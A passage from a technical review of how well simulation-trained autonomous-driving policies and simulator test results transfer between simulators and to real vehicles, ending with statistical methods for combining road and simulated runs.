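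Nobody has checked SceneFactory against a real car. Zhu and colleagues fitted 20 of its vehicle parameters to 139 manoeuvres by a more detailed simulated car, also built on PhysX. The fitted values can reproduce that car's movements and still be unrealistic. The suspension springs, for example, are so soft that the 1,800-kilogram chassis alone would compress them by about four metres. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't compared the friction model with measured braking or cornering forces either. The 47.3% therefore measures the difference between two simulators, and the drop on a real car could be larger or smaller.

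### Adding perception errors to a simple simulator

When a policy loses performance in a more detailed simulator, engineers can look for the cause and add only that to the simpler simulator. In *Closing the Modelling Gap*, a University of Waterloo thesis, Balakrishnan did this for policies that make high-level driving decisions. Balakrishnan trained the policies in WiseMove, a fast 2D simulator, then ran them in a slower 3D simulator built on the Unreal game engine for Autonomoose, an automated driving system.

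Perception errors in the 3D simulator contributed most to the loss. Balakrishnan added a crude model of these errors to WiseMove, and the resulting policy did better in the 3D simulator than a carefully written set of rules. Domain randomisation, which varied the simulated environment during training, improved the policy further. The final policy reduced failures caused by perception errors from 10% to 2.75%. It also relied less than the rules did on measured speeds, which were unreliable in the 3D simulator.

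WiseMove remained a 2D simulator throughout, so the policy improved without realistic images or a more detailed vehicle model. This supports giving a fast simulator an object list with modelled errors. However, Balakrishnan could copy the errors of a simulator that was available for study, and a real car's errors are harder to measure. The thesis also covers only a limited set of driving scenarios.

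### SUMO against CityFlow

Two simulators that look almost interchangeable can also give a policy different inputs. *Purpose in the Machine* (Chen, Carley and colleagues, 2023) compared SUMO and CityFlow, two traffic simulators that are popular for training policies that control traffic lights. CityFlow's developers reported that it was more than 20 times faster than SUMO. The study compared the quantities that such a policy would observe or be rewarded for, such as queues, waiting times and speeds, but didn't move a policy between the simulators.

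SUMO and CityFlow ran with the same roads, vehicles and routes, and CityFlow used copies of four of SUMO's car-following models. Every measure still showed a significant difference between the simulators. This finding is weaker than it sounds because the measures can't be negative and the test checked only whether their averages were above zero. Two SUMO runs with different random seeds might also differ significantly on this test.

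Errors in vehicles' travel times were about twice as large in a congested grid as in an uncongested one. Replacing CityFlow's version of the Krauss rule with SUMO's generally made no significant difference, so most of the disagreement must come from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but lane changing is one candidate. Vehicles in CityFlow change lanes only to follow their routes, whereas those in SUMO also overtake. A driving policy trained in CityFlow's traffic would never learn how to respond when another car cuts in to overtake a slower one.

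The researchers describe agreement between simulators as only a proxy for realism. They suggest starting training in the faster simulator and continuing in the more detailed one.

### The same safety tests in two simulators

Validation depends on whether a test gives the same pass-or-fail result in both simulators. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The scene was a straight road with one car and one pedestrian. In each simulator, a search program varied their speeds and the pedestrian's starting position and direction to find 400 dangerous cases. A case counted as a safety violation if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and PeVi failed to detect them.

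The researchers found almost the same number of violations in each simulator, 229 in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. But when they reran the PreScan cases in Pro-SiVIC, 151 of the violations disappeared and 38 new ones appeared. When they reran the Pro-SiVIC cases in PreScan, only 24 violations disappeared and no new ones appeared. The table compares these results with those of Sorokin and colleagues.

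| Study | System tested | Simulators | Verdicts that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues | PeVi | PreScan cases rerun in Pro-SiVIC | 47% |
| Borg and colleagues | PeVi | Pro-SiVIC cases rerun in PreScan | 6% |
| Sorokin and colleagues | Autoware Mini | Simplified simulator and CARLA | 21.5% |
| Sorokin and colleagues | FrenetiX | CommonRoad and BeamNG.tech | 37.7% |

In 106 of the 151 cases that became safe, the car and the pedestrian didn't come close in Pro-SiVIC. PeVi can't have caused this, because it only warns the driver and never brakes. Given the same starting values, the simulators must have moved the car or the pedestrian differently. In 62 of the 400 PreScan cases, the closest distance between the car and the pedestrian changed by at least 4 metres.

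The search itself causes some of these changes. It selects cases that are extreme in one simulator, and many of them will be milder in another, much as simulation optimisation bias inflates a trained policy's score. This selection effect doesn't explain why so many more verdicts changed in one direction than in the other.

PeVi also showed different weaknesses in the two simulators. In PreScan, most violations happened at speeds above about 68 kilometres per hour. In Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and walking speed mattered more. The only consistent finding was that every case above 72 kilometres per hour was a violation in both simulators. An engineer could reasonably act on that result, but a fix based on the other findings might only address a quirk of one simulator.

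To save computing time, Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a scenario's settings whether a simplified and a detailed simulator would give the same verdict. Their search program used the simplified simulator only when the classifier was confident that the two would agree. In the same search time, it found 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, although collecting the classifier's training data took extra time (7.4 hours for Autoware Mini).

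The classifier's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were about 0.87 for the Autoware Mini scenarios and 0.75 for FrenetiX. Always predicting agreement would score slightly higher, at about 0.88 and 0.77, because the simulators agree most of the time. A comparison with random choice is better evidence that the predictions help. The search found 17% more failures for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX when the classifier chose the simulator than when it was chosen at random.

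### The same test twice in one simulator

A test's verdict can also change between runs in the same simulator, and software engineers call such tests flaky. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) studies how they affect automated searches for failures, and whether machine learning can identify flaky tests with fewer reruns. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) cites this study as evidence that several common simulators don't always repeat a run exactly, and lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel as possible causes.

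Estimates of how often simulation tests are flaky vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its test cases were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025), found a third of their CARLA scenarios to be potentially flaky, with causes including software bugs and the rendering engine.

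Flakiness makes it harder to interpret disagreement between simulators. If a third of all scenarios were flaky and each failed in half its runs, two runs in the same simulator would give different results in about 17% of all scenarios. If the flaky scenarios failed in only one run in ten, the figure would be 6%. Sorokin and colleagues ran each scenario once per simulator, so some of their 21.5% and 37.7% could be variation between runs. Borg and colleagues repeated every Pro-SiVIC test 20 times and used the most common result, which makes random variation a less likely explanation for their 47%.

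Flaky tests matter for policies too. A policy that collides in one run out of ten will usually pass if the test is run only once. Discarding the test as unreliable would be worse than running it once, because conditions on real roads also vary, and a policy that passes only when the timing is favourable has a real fault.

Some researchers combine simulators to filter out errors specific to one of them. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) argues that results on which two simulators agree should be more reliable and less flaky. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tested a lane-keeping system in two general-purpose simulators and prioritized failures that occurred in both. This approach predicted the system's failures on a digital twin, a virtual copy of a particular vehicle, better than either simulator did alone, although the twin was itself a simulation.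 Prioritizing shared failures reduces false alarms but risks dismissing a real fault that only one simulator can reproduce, so an engineer making a safety decision should investigate a failure in either.

### Do benchmarks rank policies in the same order?

Developers often use simulators to choose the better of two policies. The scores can then be inaccurate as long as they rank the policies correctly. The best recent comparison comes from *Lao Siji*, which ran seven camera-based driving models on three closed-loop reconstruction simulators (AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey) and one open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM. Most of these models learned mainly by imitation, not reinforcement learning.

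The Lao Siji model adapts openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software, and was trained further in AlpaSim. Higher scores are better on every benchmark, but the scales differ.

| Model | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey | NAVSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lao Siji | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 | 88.7 |
| py123d_garage | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 | 88.6 |
| openpilot | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 | 80.5 |
| DrivoR | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 | 90.1 |
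| WA-JEPA | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 | 91.7 |
| AutoVLA | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 | 89.2 |
| UniAD | 0.119 | 0.327 | 4.6 | – |

Seven models make 21 pairs. AlpaSim and HUGSIM rank the models in the same order in 12 of them, little better than chance. The order matches in 16 pairs for AlpaSim and Odyssey, and in 15 for HUGSIM and Odyssey. For NAVSIM and AlpaSim, it matches in only 5 of the 15 pairs that have scores from both. A developer who chose between two of these models by their open-loop NAVSIM scores would usually pick the one that did worse in AlpaSim.

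These counts are rough. The top three models on HUGSIM are within 0.004 of each other, and each score is uncertain by about 0.03, so their order there is not meaningful. The original openpilot also accounts for four of the nine disagreements between AlpaSim and HUGSIM. It has no route input and often stalls, which lowers its score more on HUGSIM. It still had the best collision score of all the models on HUGSIM, because it moved so little.

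Training data also distorts the ranking. Lao Siji and py123d_garage both trained on scenes from AlpaSim, and they lead there by a wide margin. WA-JEPA, which did not train on those scenes, scores less than half as high as they do on AlpaSim but matches them on HUGSIM. Lao Siji also trained on recordings that overlap with 68 of Odyssey's 100 routes. In the closed-loop tests, py123d_garage received points from the recorded route as a guide.

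Lao Siji's lead over py123d_garage in AlpaSim comes from a layer of rules between its learned policy and the simulated car, rather than from the policy itself. Among other things, these rules limit speed according to the distance to the vehicle ahead. Without them, Lao Siji scored 0.785, statistically level with py123d_garage's 0.774. Researchers who move a policy between simulators therefore need to record which surrounding software moves with it.

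KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that version 0.2 of py123d_garage matches the best published policies of its kind on six benchmarks, with the same weights on each. The comparison covers only policies that learned by imitating human driving, without closed-loop training or benchmark-specific tuning. This is good evidence that one policy can do well in several simulators, but it doesn't test whether those simulators would rank a set of policies in the same order.

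Large improvements seem to carry over between simulators better than small differences do. The extra training that turned openpilot into Lao Siji raised its score on all four benchmarks, including from 0.182 to 0.460 on HUGSIM and from 11.2 to 49.4 on Odyssey, even though the closed-loop part ran only in AlpaSim. Most of the HUGSIM gain came from finishing more of the route. A developer could reasonably use the benchmarks to check that a car now turns at junctions instead of stalling, but not to choose between Lao Siji and py123d_garage.

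## Trials of simulation-trained policies on real vehicles

Researchers have run simulation-trained policies on passenger cars, a van, a racing car and smaller vehicles, and many of the policies could drive them. But the trials were short and mostly at low speed, and nearly every team had to add something between the policy and the vehicle.

### Early trials with full-size cars

In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving* (2019), Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues trained steering policies in CARLA and ran them on a full-size passenger car. They cite an earlier policy, trained mostly on synthetic images, that drove a one-person vehicle well on a rural road.

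The policies received a small camera image and a copy in which a separate network had labelled each pixel as road, road marking or anything else. They also received the car's speed and acceleration and an instruction such as "turn left". Ten times a second, the policy chose a steering angle, while a conventional controller held the speed constant. Each policy trained on simulated roads without moving cars or pedestrians for about 100 million frames, or 115 days of driving.

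The researchers tested ten kinds of policy in more than 400 drives at 15 to 30 kilometres per hour. The nine routes totalled about 2.5 kilometres, and about half of them had a simulated copy in the training maps. The drives took place in real traffic, so the safety driver sometimes had to take over in situations the training never covered.

The worst policy was trained with a single weather setting, low-quality graphics and no distortion of the camera images. Policies that chose from a fixed list of steering angles made the car wobble from side to side, but further training with a penalty on large network weights and less random exploration almost eliminated the wobble. A policy that received only the labelled image did slightly worse than one that also received the original image.

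Two faults came from the training setup. CARLA's first two towns have only double-line road markings, so policies trained there did not respond to single lines in real footage. The reward caused the other fault by encouraging the car to follow straight lines between checkpoints. On one bend the checkpoints were so far apart that the line between them crossed the kerb, and the real car followed it. The team noticed the mistake only after that test. A more realistic simulator would not have prevented it, because the car did on the road what it had learned to do in simulation.

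### Replacing the camera image with an overhead map

The labelled image is an intermediate representation, a simplified description of the scene that a program can compute from both simulated and real sensors. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used an overhead map instead. They started with a policy trained in CARLA on a map with 14 layers, including road, lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians. A vision-language model, which relates images to text, helped compute the reward during training but is not used when the policy drives.

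CARLA supplies this map without errors, but a real van has to work it out from its camera. First, a network named SegFormer labels every pixel. A geometric formula then places the labels on the ground, on the assumption that the road is flat. If the camera is at height $h$ and a pixel lies at an angle $\theta$ below the horizon, the distance to that point on the road is

$$d = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

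The van's camera is 1.7 metres high, so a point on the road 9.6 degrees below the horizon is 10 metres away. If braking tips the camera down by one degree, the formula gives a distance of 11.2 metres for the same point.

Huang and colleagues compared the resulting map with CARLA's true map in 200 frames. It marked 51% of the area as road, compared with 31% in the true map, and the two road areas overlapped in 35% of their combined area. For lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, the overlap was below 1%. The policy therefore gets a usable outline of the road ahead, but only approximate positions for other road users and no information about what is behind the van.

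The van also responds differently to commands from CARLA's default car. The researchers therefore changed the policy's output from steering and throttle to a path curvature $\kappa$ and a desired speed. A bicycle-model formula converts the curvature into a steering angle for a vehicle with wheelbase $L$:

$$\delta = \arctan(L\kappa)$$

For a bend with a 10-metre radius, the steering angle is 16 degrees for the CARLA car and 20 degrees for the longer van. A conventional controller handles the speed. To use another vehicle, an engineer only has to enter its wheelbase and steering limit and adjust three speed-control settings.

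However, the van can't follow every command. The paper gives the CARLA car a steering limit of 70 degrees, so the policy can command a turn with a radius of about 1 metre. The van's limit is 38.5 degrees, which allows a radius of about 4.6 metres. The van therefore reaches full lock at less than a quarter of the maximum curvature the policy can command.

The policy first learned the new commands for a million steps while still receiving CARLA's true map, then trained for another 500,000 steps with maps computed from CARLA's camera images. An earlier attempt to introduce both changes together was unstable.

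### A bound on the loss

Huang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the policy's expected total reward on the real vehicle, $J_{\text{real}}$:

$$J_{\text{real}} \ge J_{\text{sim}} - C_1\,\epsilon_{\text{seg}} - C_2\,\epsilon_{\text{pid}} - \frac{C_3\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The three subtracted terms cover errors in labelling the image, errors in following the commanded path and speed, and the remaining difference $\delta$ between the maps in the second training phase and those on the road. $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are constants.

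The last term has the same weakness as the simulation lemma, because it grows with the square of the planning horizon. The training used a discount factor of 0.98, so $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 2,500. In a related theorem in the paper, the constant is twice the maximum reward per step. If that maximum is 1, a difference of 0.01 allows a loss of 50 points, the highest possible score. The bound is useful as a list of errors to reduce, but it can't be used to predict how well the van will drive. It also has no separate term for drivers who behave differently from CARLA's.

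### The van in CARLA and on the road

Switching to the new commands and the camera-derived map reduced the share of test routes the policy completed in CARLA from 57% to 27%. With the new commands but the true map, it completed 37%. Two policies trained with other rewards completed 20% after both changes.

The original policy also completed 20% of routes when it received the camera-derived map without further training. The extra training therefore added only about two completed routes in 30, which could be chance. In its 22 failed runs, the fully adapted policy collided 9 times and ran a red light 13 times. In four CARLA towns that were not part of its training, it completed at most 10% of routes, and so did the original policy. The changes to inputs and commands can't explain that failure, since the original policy had neither.

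The road trials took place in Madison, Wisconsin, on a single day in December 2025, using a full-size electric Ford E-Transit van. The researchers tested the main policy, DriveVLM-RL, and an alternative, VLM-RL, which had the same inputs and commands but was trained with a simpler reward. Each policy drove 20 trials per scenario.

| Scenario | DriveVLM-RL succeeded | VLM-RL succeeded |
|---|---|---|
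| Following a car | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Passing a stationary obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene in 4 of DriveVLM-RL's trials and 16 of VLM-RL's. DriveVLM-RL's other failure must have been a trial in which the van stayed safe but didn't finish in time.

These success rates are much higher than the 27% in CARLA because the tasks were much easier. The van drove at about 4 to 11 kilometres per hour on straight or slightly curved roads, without traffic lights or dense traffic. Huang and colleagues say the two sets of results are not comparable. The real-world rates are also very uncertain, since 15 successes in 20 trials are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from 51% to 91%.

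It isn't clear how much the policy itself contributed to the stopping. When the researchers replayed recorded camera frames through DriveVLM-RL, its desired speed at the stop sign fell only from 32.4 to 30.0 kilometres per hour in frames with a hazard. On the road, a safety layer limited the van to 15 kilometres per hour, and in the published pseudocode it also applies full braking when an obstacle comes too close. The safety layer can't explain the whole result, because VLM-RL used the same one and did far worse. But each adapted policy came from a single training run, so the comparison doesn't establish that one reward is generally better.

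### One policy in two vehicles

In *MILER*, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) trained a policy directly on overhead maps, without rendering camera images. Their simulator generates random landscapes in which each cell is drivable, semi-drivable (such as tall grass) or blocked, and it uses a bicycle model for the car's motion. Training on a billion samples took 68 hours on one server GPU, or about 4,100 samples per second.

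On the real vehicle, the perception network BEVFusion combines camera and lidar data into a map with the same categories. The policy also gets a rough route and has to avoid any obstacles along it.

Unusually, the policy's commands go to a virtual car, which moves according to the same bicycle model as in training. A conventional controller then makes the real vehicle follow the virtual one. The program shifts and rotates the map so that the policy receives the view from the virtual car's position. The real vehicle's delays therefore don't affect the policy, as long as the controller keeps the two vehicles close together. The researchers also limited the simulated car's acceleration and steering to what both real vehicles could achieve.

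The same policy drove two vehicles weighing 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes, although training used only the lighter one's wheelbase. Each attempted three laps of a 3-kilometre test track with hairpin bends, barriers, containers and stretches of grass and gravel. Together they covered 17.3 kilometres without human intervention, at up to 33.6 kilometres per hour.

The heavier vehicle did not finish its last lap, a failure that a count of interventions alone would not include. It stopped at a narrow gap it had driven through on the previous lap because the map now showed the gap as too small. The researchers attribute this mainly to rain and darkness.

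When the team sent the policy's commands directly to the heavier vehicle, the vehicle failed to take the first bend and stopped in front of an obstacle. This is strong evidence that the policy needed the virtual car, but it does not show that every policy needs one.

Another test measured how much perception contributed to the differences between the vehicles. On a paved track without obstacles, their paths were 12.4 centimetres apart on average and their speeds differed by 0.32 metres per second. When both received identical maps from a road database, the differences fell to 7.8 centimetres and 0.15 metres per second. About half of the speed difference therefore came from how each vehicle's sensors registered the scene.

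The highest sideways acceleration was 2.19 metres per second squared, well within the range where a bicycle model is accurate on asphalt, so the trial shows little about driving near the limit of grip. All the obstacles were stationary. Even after a billion samples, the policy hadn't learned to swing wide before a hairpin bend as a human driver would.

### The price of domain randomisation

While MILER's controller compensates for vehicle differences during driving, domain randomisation prepares the policy for them during training. In *On Learning Racing Policies with Reinforcement Learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) measured how much domain randomisation reduced performance on a one-eighth-scale racing car. At the start of each training episode, they multiplied parameters of the simulated car by random factors averaging 1. With a standard deviation of 10%, a friction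 coefficient of 0.6 would become a value between about 0.48 and 0.72 in 95% of episodes.

More variation in friction during training generally made the real car slower but kept it closer to the track. Varying every parameter, including mass and weight distribution, made it slower and less accurate than varying friction alone. The researchers explain that the policy has no memory, so it can't identify which version of the car it is driving and has to be cautious enough for all of them. They settled on a 2% variation in friction.

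Memory may not be enough for a policy to adapt to a real car's dynamics. Osiński and colleagues varied the simulated car's steering response, delay and target speed during training, but the resulting policies drove poorly on the real car, and the one with memory did slightly worse than the one without. They suspect that the variations didn't match the real car or that the networks with memory overfitted. Similar variation helped the Tartu policies, but only when they were transferred to the CARLA simulator.

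Osiński and colleagues found visual variation much more helpful. A likely reason is that rain or a darker image rarely changes the correct steering angle, so the policy can learn to ignore it. But a car that steers 10% more sharply needs a different command, and a policy that can't identify the car has to output a compromise between the commands that suit different cars.

### Fitting the simulator to the vehicle

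In system identification, engineers measure the vehicle and set the simulator to match, so they don't have to prepare the policy for every possible vehicle. This can be very simple. Osiński and colleagues measured only the car's maximum steering angle and the delay before a steering command took effect, then applied both values in CARLA.

Amano and Azumi (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility*, fitted 13 parameters for an electric wheelchair. They drove the real wheelchair through four manoeuvres, replayed the same commands in simulation, and searched for the parameters $\theta$ that minimised

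$$J(\theta) = \sum_{k}\sqrt{\frac{1}{T_k}\sum_{t=1}^{T_k}\left\|p^{(k)}_{\text{sim}}(t,\theta) - p^{(k)}_{\text{real}}(t)\right\|^2}$$

For each manoeuvre $k$, the square root is the typical distance between the simulated and real positions over the manoeuvre's $T_k$ time steps. The search tried 500 combinations. On a figure-eight that the search had not used, the error fell from 85 to 11 centimetres.

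The real positions came from counting wheel rotations, which misses some sideways slipping, so the true error may be larger. Amano and Azumi also warn against reading the fitted values as physical measurements. For example, the air drag coefficient rose from 0.2 to 1.13, which may only compensate for another error in the simulator. Such values can work well at the speeds and on the floor used for data collection but fail at other speeds or on other floors.

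A policy trained in this simulator then steered the wheelchair around a cardboard box in a corridor using only camera images, at no more than 0.3 metres per second.

Czechmanowski and colleagues used 36 minutes of recorded driving to fit their model car's tyres and actuators. For the steering they used

$$\dot\delta = \frac{\delta_{\text{ref}} - \delta}{T_\delta}$$

where $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the commanded angle, $\delta$ is the actual one and $T_\delta$ sets how slowly the wheels respond. A policy trained without the actuator models had a best lap of 6.43 seconds, compared with 5.56 with them. It steered too late because it had never encountered the lag.

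The 5.56-second lap was also faster than those of an expert human driver (5.85 seconds) and a conventional controller that used the same vehicle model (5.64 seconds). Over 20 laps, though, the policy's average lead over the controller was under 0.04 seconds, far less than the variation between laps, and the controller kept closer to the track. The policy received its position from an external motion-capture system, which a car on a road would not have.

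Even with an accurately fitted simulator, not every policy transferred to the real car. One version that set the wheel speed directly did as well in simulation as one that set how quickly the speed changed, but on the real car it ran more than 20 centimetres over the track boundary and couldn't complete ten laps without crashing. The better version resembles MILER's policy, which also controls rates of change so that its commands can't jump abruptly.

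### Continuing to learn on the real car

When fitting isn't enough, training can continue on the vehicle. Remonda, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing*, did this with a full-size driverless racing car on an oval track. They trained a world model, a network that predicts how the car will move and what reward it will get. The training data came from a dynamic bicycle model and from Assetto Corsa, a racing simulator with more detailed physics. The car's planner uses the world model to compare short sequences of actions, and scores each sequence as

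$$G = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\left(\hat r_h - \lambda u_h\right) + \gamma^H\left(\bar Q_H - \lambda u_H\right)$$

Here $\hat r_h$ is the predicted reward at step $h$, and $\bar Q_H$ is an estimate of all rewards after the sequence ends, averaged over several networks. The term $u$ measures how much the networks' estimates differ, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for that difference. The estimates tend to differ in situations with little data, so the penalty discourages actions whose results are hard to predict. In a test in Assetto Corsa, removing the penalty cut the average distance between failures from about 61 kilometres to 13.

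The real trials had four stages of eight episodes. Before the first stage, the researchers collected 11 minutes of real driving, including full-throttle acceleration and circles at different speeds. The car kept learning during each stage, and its new data carried over to the next.

| Real data before the stage | Successful episodes | Best valid time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | None |
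| 18 minutes | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 51.43 s |
| 39 minutes | 6 of 8 (75%) | 50.18 s |
| 44 minutes | 8 of 8 (100%) | 49.55 s |

A conventional controller took 52.47 seconds. With so few episodes, the improvement from six to eight successes could be luck, but the improvement from three to eight probably isn't.

Simulated driving still made up almost 99% of the training data at the last stage. When the team trained with real data alone, the car's control was so erratic that they stopped the test for safety. They don't report a real-car test after training on simulated data alone, so the results don't show how well the car would have driven without the first 11 minutes of real data. In Assetto Corsa, domain randomisation of the simpler model didn't make up for leaving out data from the more detailed simulator.

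Fine-tuning can also ruin a policy that worked. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala et al., 2026) reports more than 100 real training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a remote-controlled racing car that had to park. The training algorithm uses a network to estimate how good each action is and shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. After training in simulation, some of those estimates are too high for the real robot. The policy moves towards those actions, which lead to unfamiliar situations where the estimates are even less accurate.

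The researchers stabilized training by keeping simulated data in the training set and updating the estimates several times before each change to the policy. In their simplified analysis, each update multiplies the remaining error by a factor $q$ below 1, so $M$ updates leave at most $q^M$ of it. If $q$ is 0.9, 20 updates leave at most about 12% of the error. Remonda and colleagues also kept simulated laps in their training data.

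Training on a real vehicle still requires a safe place to make mistakes. The racing car had an empty track, but there is no comparably safe place for a policy to learn how pedestrians react.

### What the trials leave untested

The table compares the trials. For Sim2Real-AD, it covers only DriveVLM-RL.

| Trial | Simulator | Speed | Setting | Amount of driving | Interventions or failures | Real data used |
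|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osiński and colleagues | CARLA | 15–30 km/h | Nine routes with real traffic | Over 400 drives | Safety driver took over when necessary | Labelled images for the segmentation network |
| Sim2Real-AD | CARLA | About 4–11 km/h | Three staged scenarios | 60 trials | 11 failures; 4 interventions at the stop sign | None for the policy; about 35 minutes of setup |
| MILER | Overhead maps and a bicycle model | Up to 33.6 km/h | Test track, stationary obstacles | 17.3 km | No interventions; one vehicle stopped early | None for the policy |
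| Remonda and colleagues | Dynamic bicycle model and Assetto Corsa | Stage averages of 40–55 km/h | Empty oval track | 32 episodes | 10 failed episodes | 11 minutes at first, 44 before the last stage |
| Czechmanowski and colleagues | Fitted bicycle model with detailed tyres | About 11 km/h on average | 17-metre track, model car | 20 laps | Small departures from the track | 36 minutes to fit the simulator |
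| Amano and Azumi | AWSIM, a game-engine simulator | Up to 1.1 km/h | Corridor with one box | Runs of a few metres | No collisions | Short drives to fit the simulator |

The phrase "no real data" applies only to the policy's training. In Sim2Real-AD, for example, the SegFormer network had already been trained on real street images. The developers didn't need to collect their own, but the complete system still depended on real data.

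The distances are far too short to measure safety. If MILER needed an intervention every 5.8 kilometres on average, it would still have about a 5% chance of covering 17.3 kilometres without one. By the same calculation, a policy would have to drive about 2.4 million kilometres without a crash to support the claim that its crash rate is no higher than the American rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres.

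Low-speed trials fail to reveal several kinds of simulator error. A vehicle braking at 4 metres per second squared needs about 1.1 metres to stop from 3 metres per second, but 28 metres to stop from 15 metres per second. The van's overhead map extends at most 20 metres ahead, so at city speeds the same policy would often detect an obstacle too late to stop. Slow driving also rarely brings the tyres near the limit of their grip.

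These trials need a safety driver, whose interventions make the results harder to interpret. After the driver takes over, nobody knows whether the policy would have braked in time. A cautious driver also intervenes more often than a relaxed one for the same policy.

The biggest omission in these trials is interaction with other road users. MILER, the racing car, the model car and the wheelchair had no moving traffic around them. The van had a car to follow and sometimes encountered a pedestrian, in scenarios the researchers had arranged. Osiński and colleagues tested their policies in real traffic but had trained them without any. These trials therefore provide almost no evidence on whether simulated drivers are realistic enough for training a policy to merge or negotiate a junction.

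Trials on real vehicles also rarely isolate the effect of simulator fidelity. To do so, researchers would have to train the same policy in two versions of a simulator and test both resulting policies on the same vehicle. Czechmanowski and colleagues did this by leaving out the actuator models, and Osiński and colleagues came close by reducing the visual variety. Most other real-vehicle comparisons changed the reward, the commands or the amount of real data instead.

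## How well simulated scores predict road scores

Road testing alone can't show that a driving policy is safer than human drivers, because serious crashes are too rare. Simulated runs could supply much of the missing evidence if a policy's score in simulation predicts its score on the road well. The best way to check this is to have a policy drive the same scene once in simulation and once in a real vehicle. Only a few groups have published such comparisons, mostly with small robots.

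### How far a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a car would have to drive without a failure to show that its failure rate is below a given limit. If $R$ is the chance of completing one mile without a failure, the chance of completing $n$ miles is $R^n$. A car that only just misses the limit could still get through the test by luck. To claim with confidence $C$ that the car is better than the limit, the chance of that has to be no more than $1-C$:

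$$R^n = 1 - C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. For that rate and 95% confidence, the formula gives 275 million miles, or about 440 million kilometres. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

For rare failures, the formula gives roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. Reported injuries happen about 70 times as often as deaths, so a test for injuries would take about 4 million miles. Road testing can therefore produce good evidence about ordinary crashes much sooner than about deaths.

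The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it applies only if no one dies during the test. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. To measure the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate.

A bigger fleet would finish the test sooner but wouldn't make it safer, because cars as dangerous as human drivers would still be involved in about three deaths over 275 million miles. Developers also keep changing their driving policies, and after a major change the earlier miles are weaker evidence about the new version.

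### Combining road runs with simulated ones

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, describe a way to get more information from a small number of road runs. Suppose engineers want to know how close a policy comes to other vehicles on average. They record the closest distance $F_i$ in each of $n$ road runs, then simulate the same scenes and record the simulated distances $G_i$. They also simulate $k$ extra scenes that have no matching road run, which gives the distances $G'_j$. Their estimate of the road average is

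$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i - \beta G_i\right) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

where $\beta$ sets how much weight the simulator gets. The estimate is the road average plus a correction, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the two simulated averages. It adjusts for road runs that happened to cover unusually easy or hard scenes. This is the control variate method that Liu, Neary and colleagues used in training, with the road in place of the high-fidelity simulator.

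For example, suppose the average distance is 10 metres on the road, 12 metres in simulations of the same scenes, and 11.5 metres in the extra simulations. With $\beta = 1$, the estimate is 10 + 11.5 − 12, or 9.5 metres. The simulated distances are 2 metres too long on average, but this error is in both simulated averages, so it cancels out. A simulator that doubled every distance would be just as useful, with $\beta$ half as large.

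A biased simulator can therefore still help if its errors are consistent. A simulator that is right on average helps very little if it is 5 metres too high in one scene and 5 metres too low in the next. The correlation $\rho$ between the road and simulated results measures this consistency. With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

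The fraction in front is the variance with road runs alone, and the bracket is the share that remains after adding the simulations.

Luo and colleagues tested this on a real car at intersections, using 138 paired runs and 781 extra simulated runs. The paired results had a correlation of 0.995. At that correlation, the formula gives a variance about 0.16 times that of the 138 road runs alone, equivalent to about 870 road runs. The estimated variance actually fell by 82.9%, equivalent to about 807 road runs. The estimated closest distance changed from 10.6 to 9.6 (presumably metres), and its 95% margin of error shrank from about 2.0 to 0.8.

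The table uses the formula to show how many road runs the same 138 pairs would be worth at other correlations.

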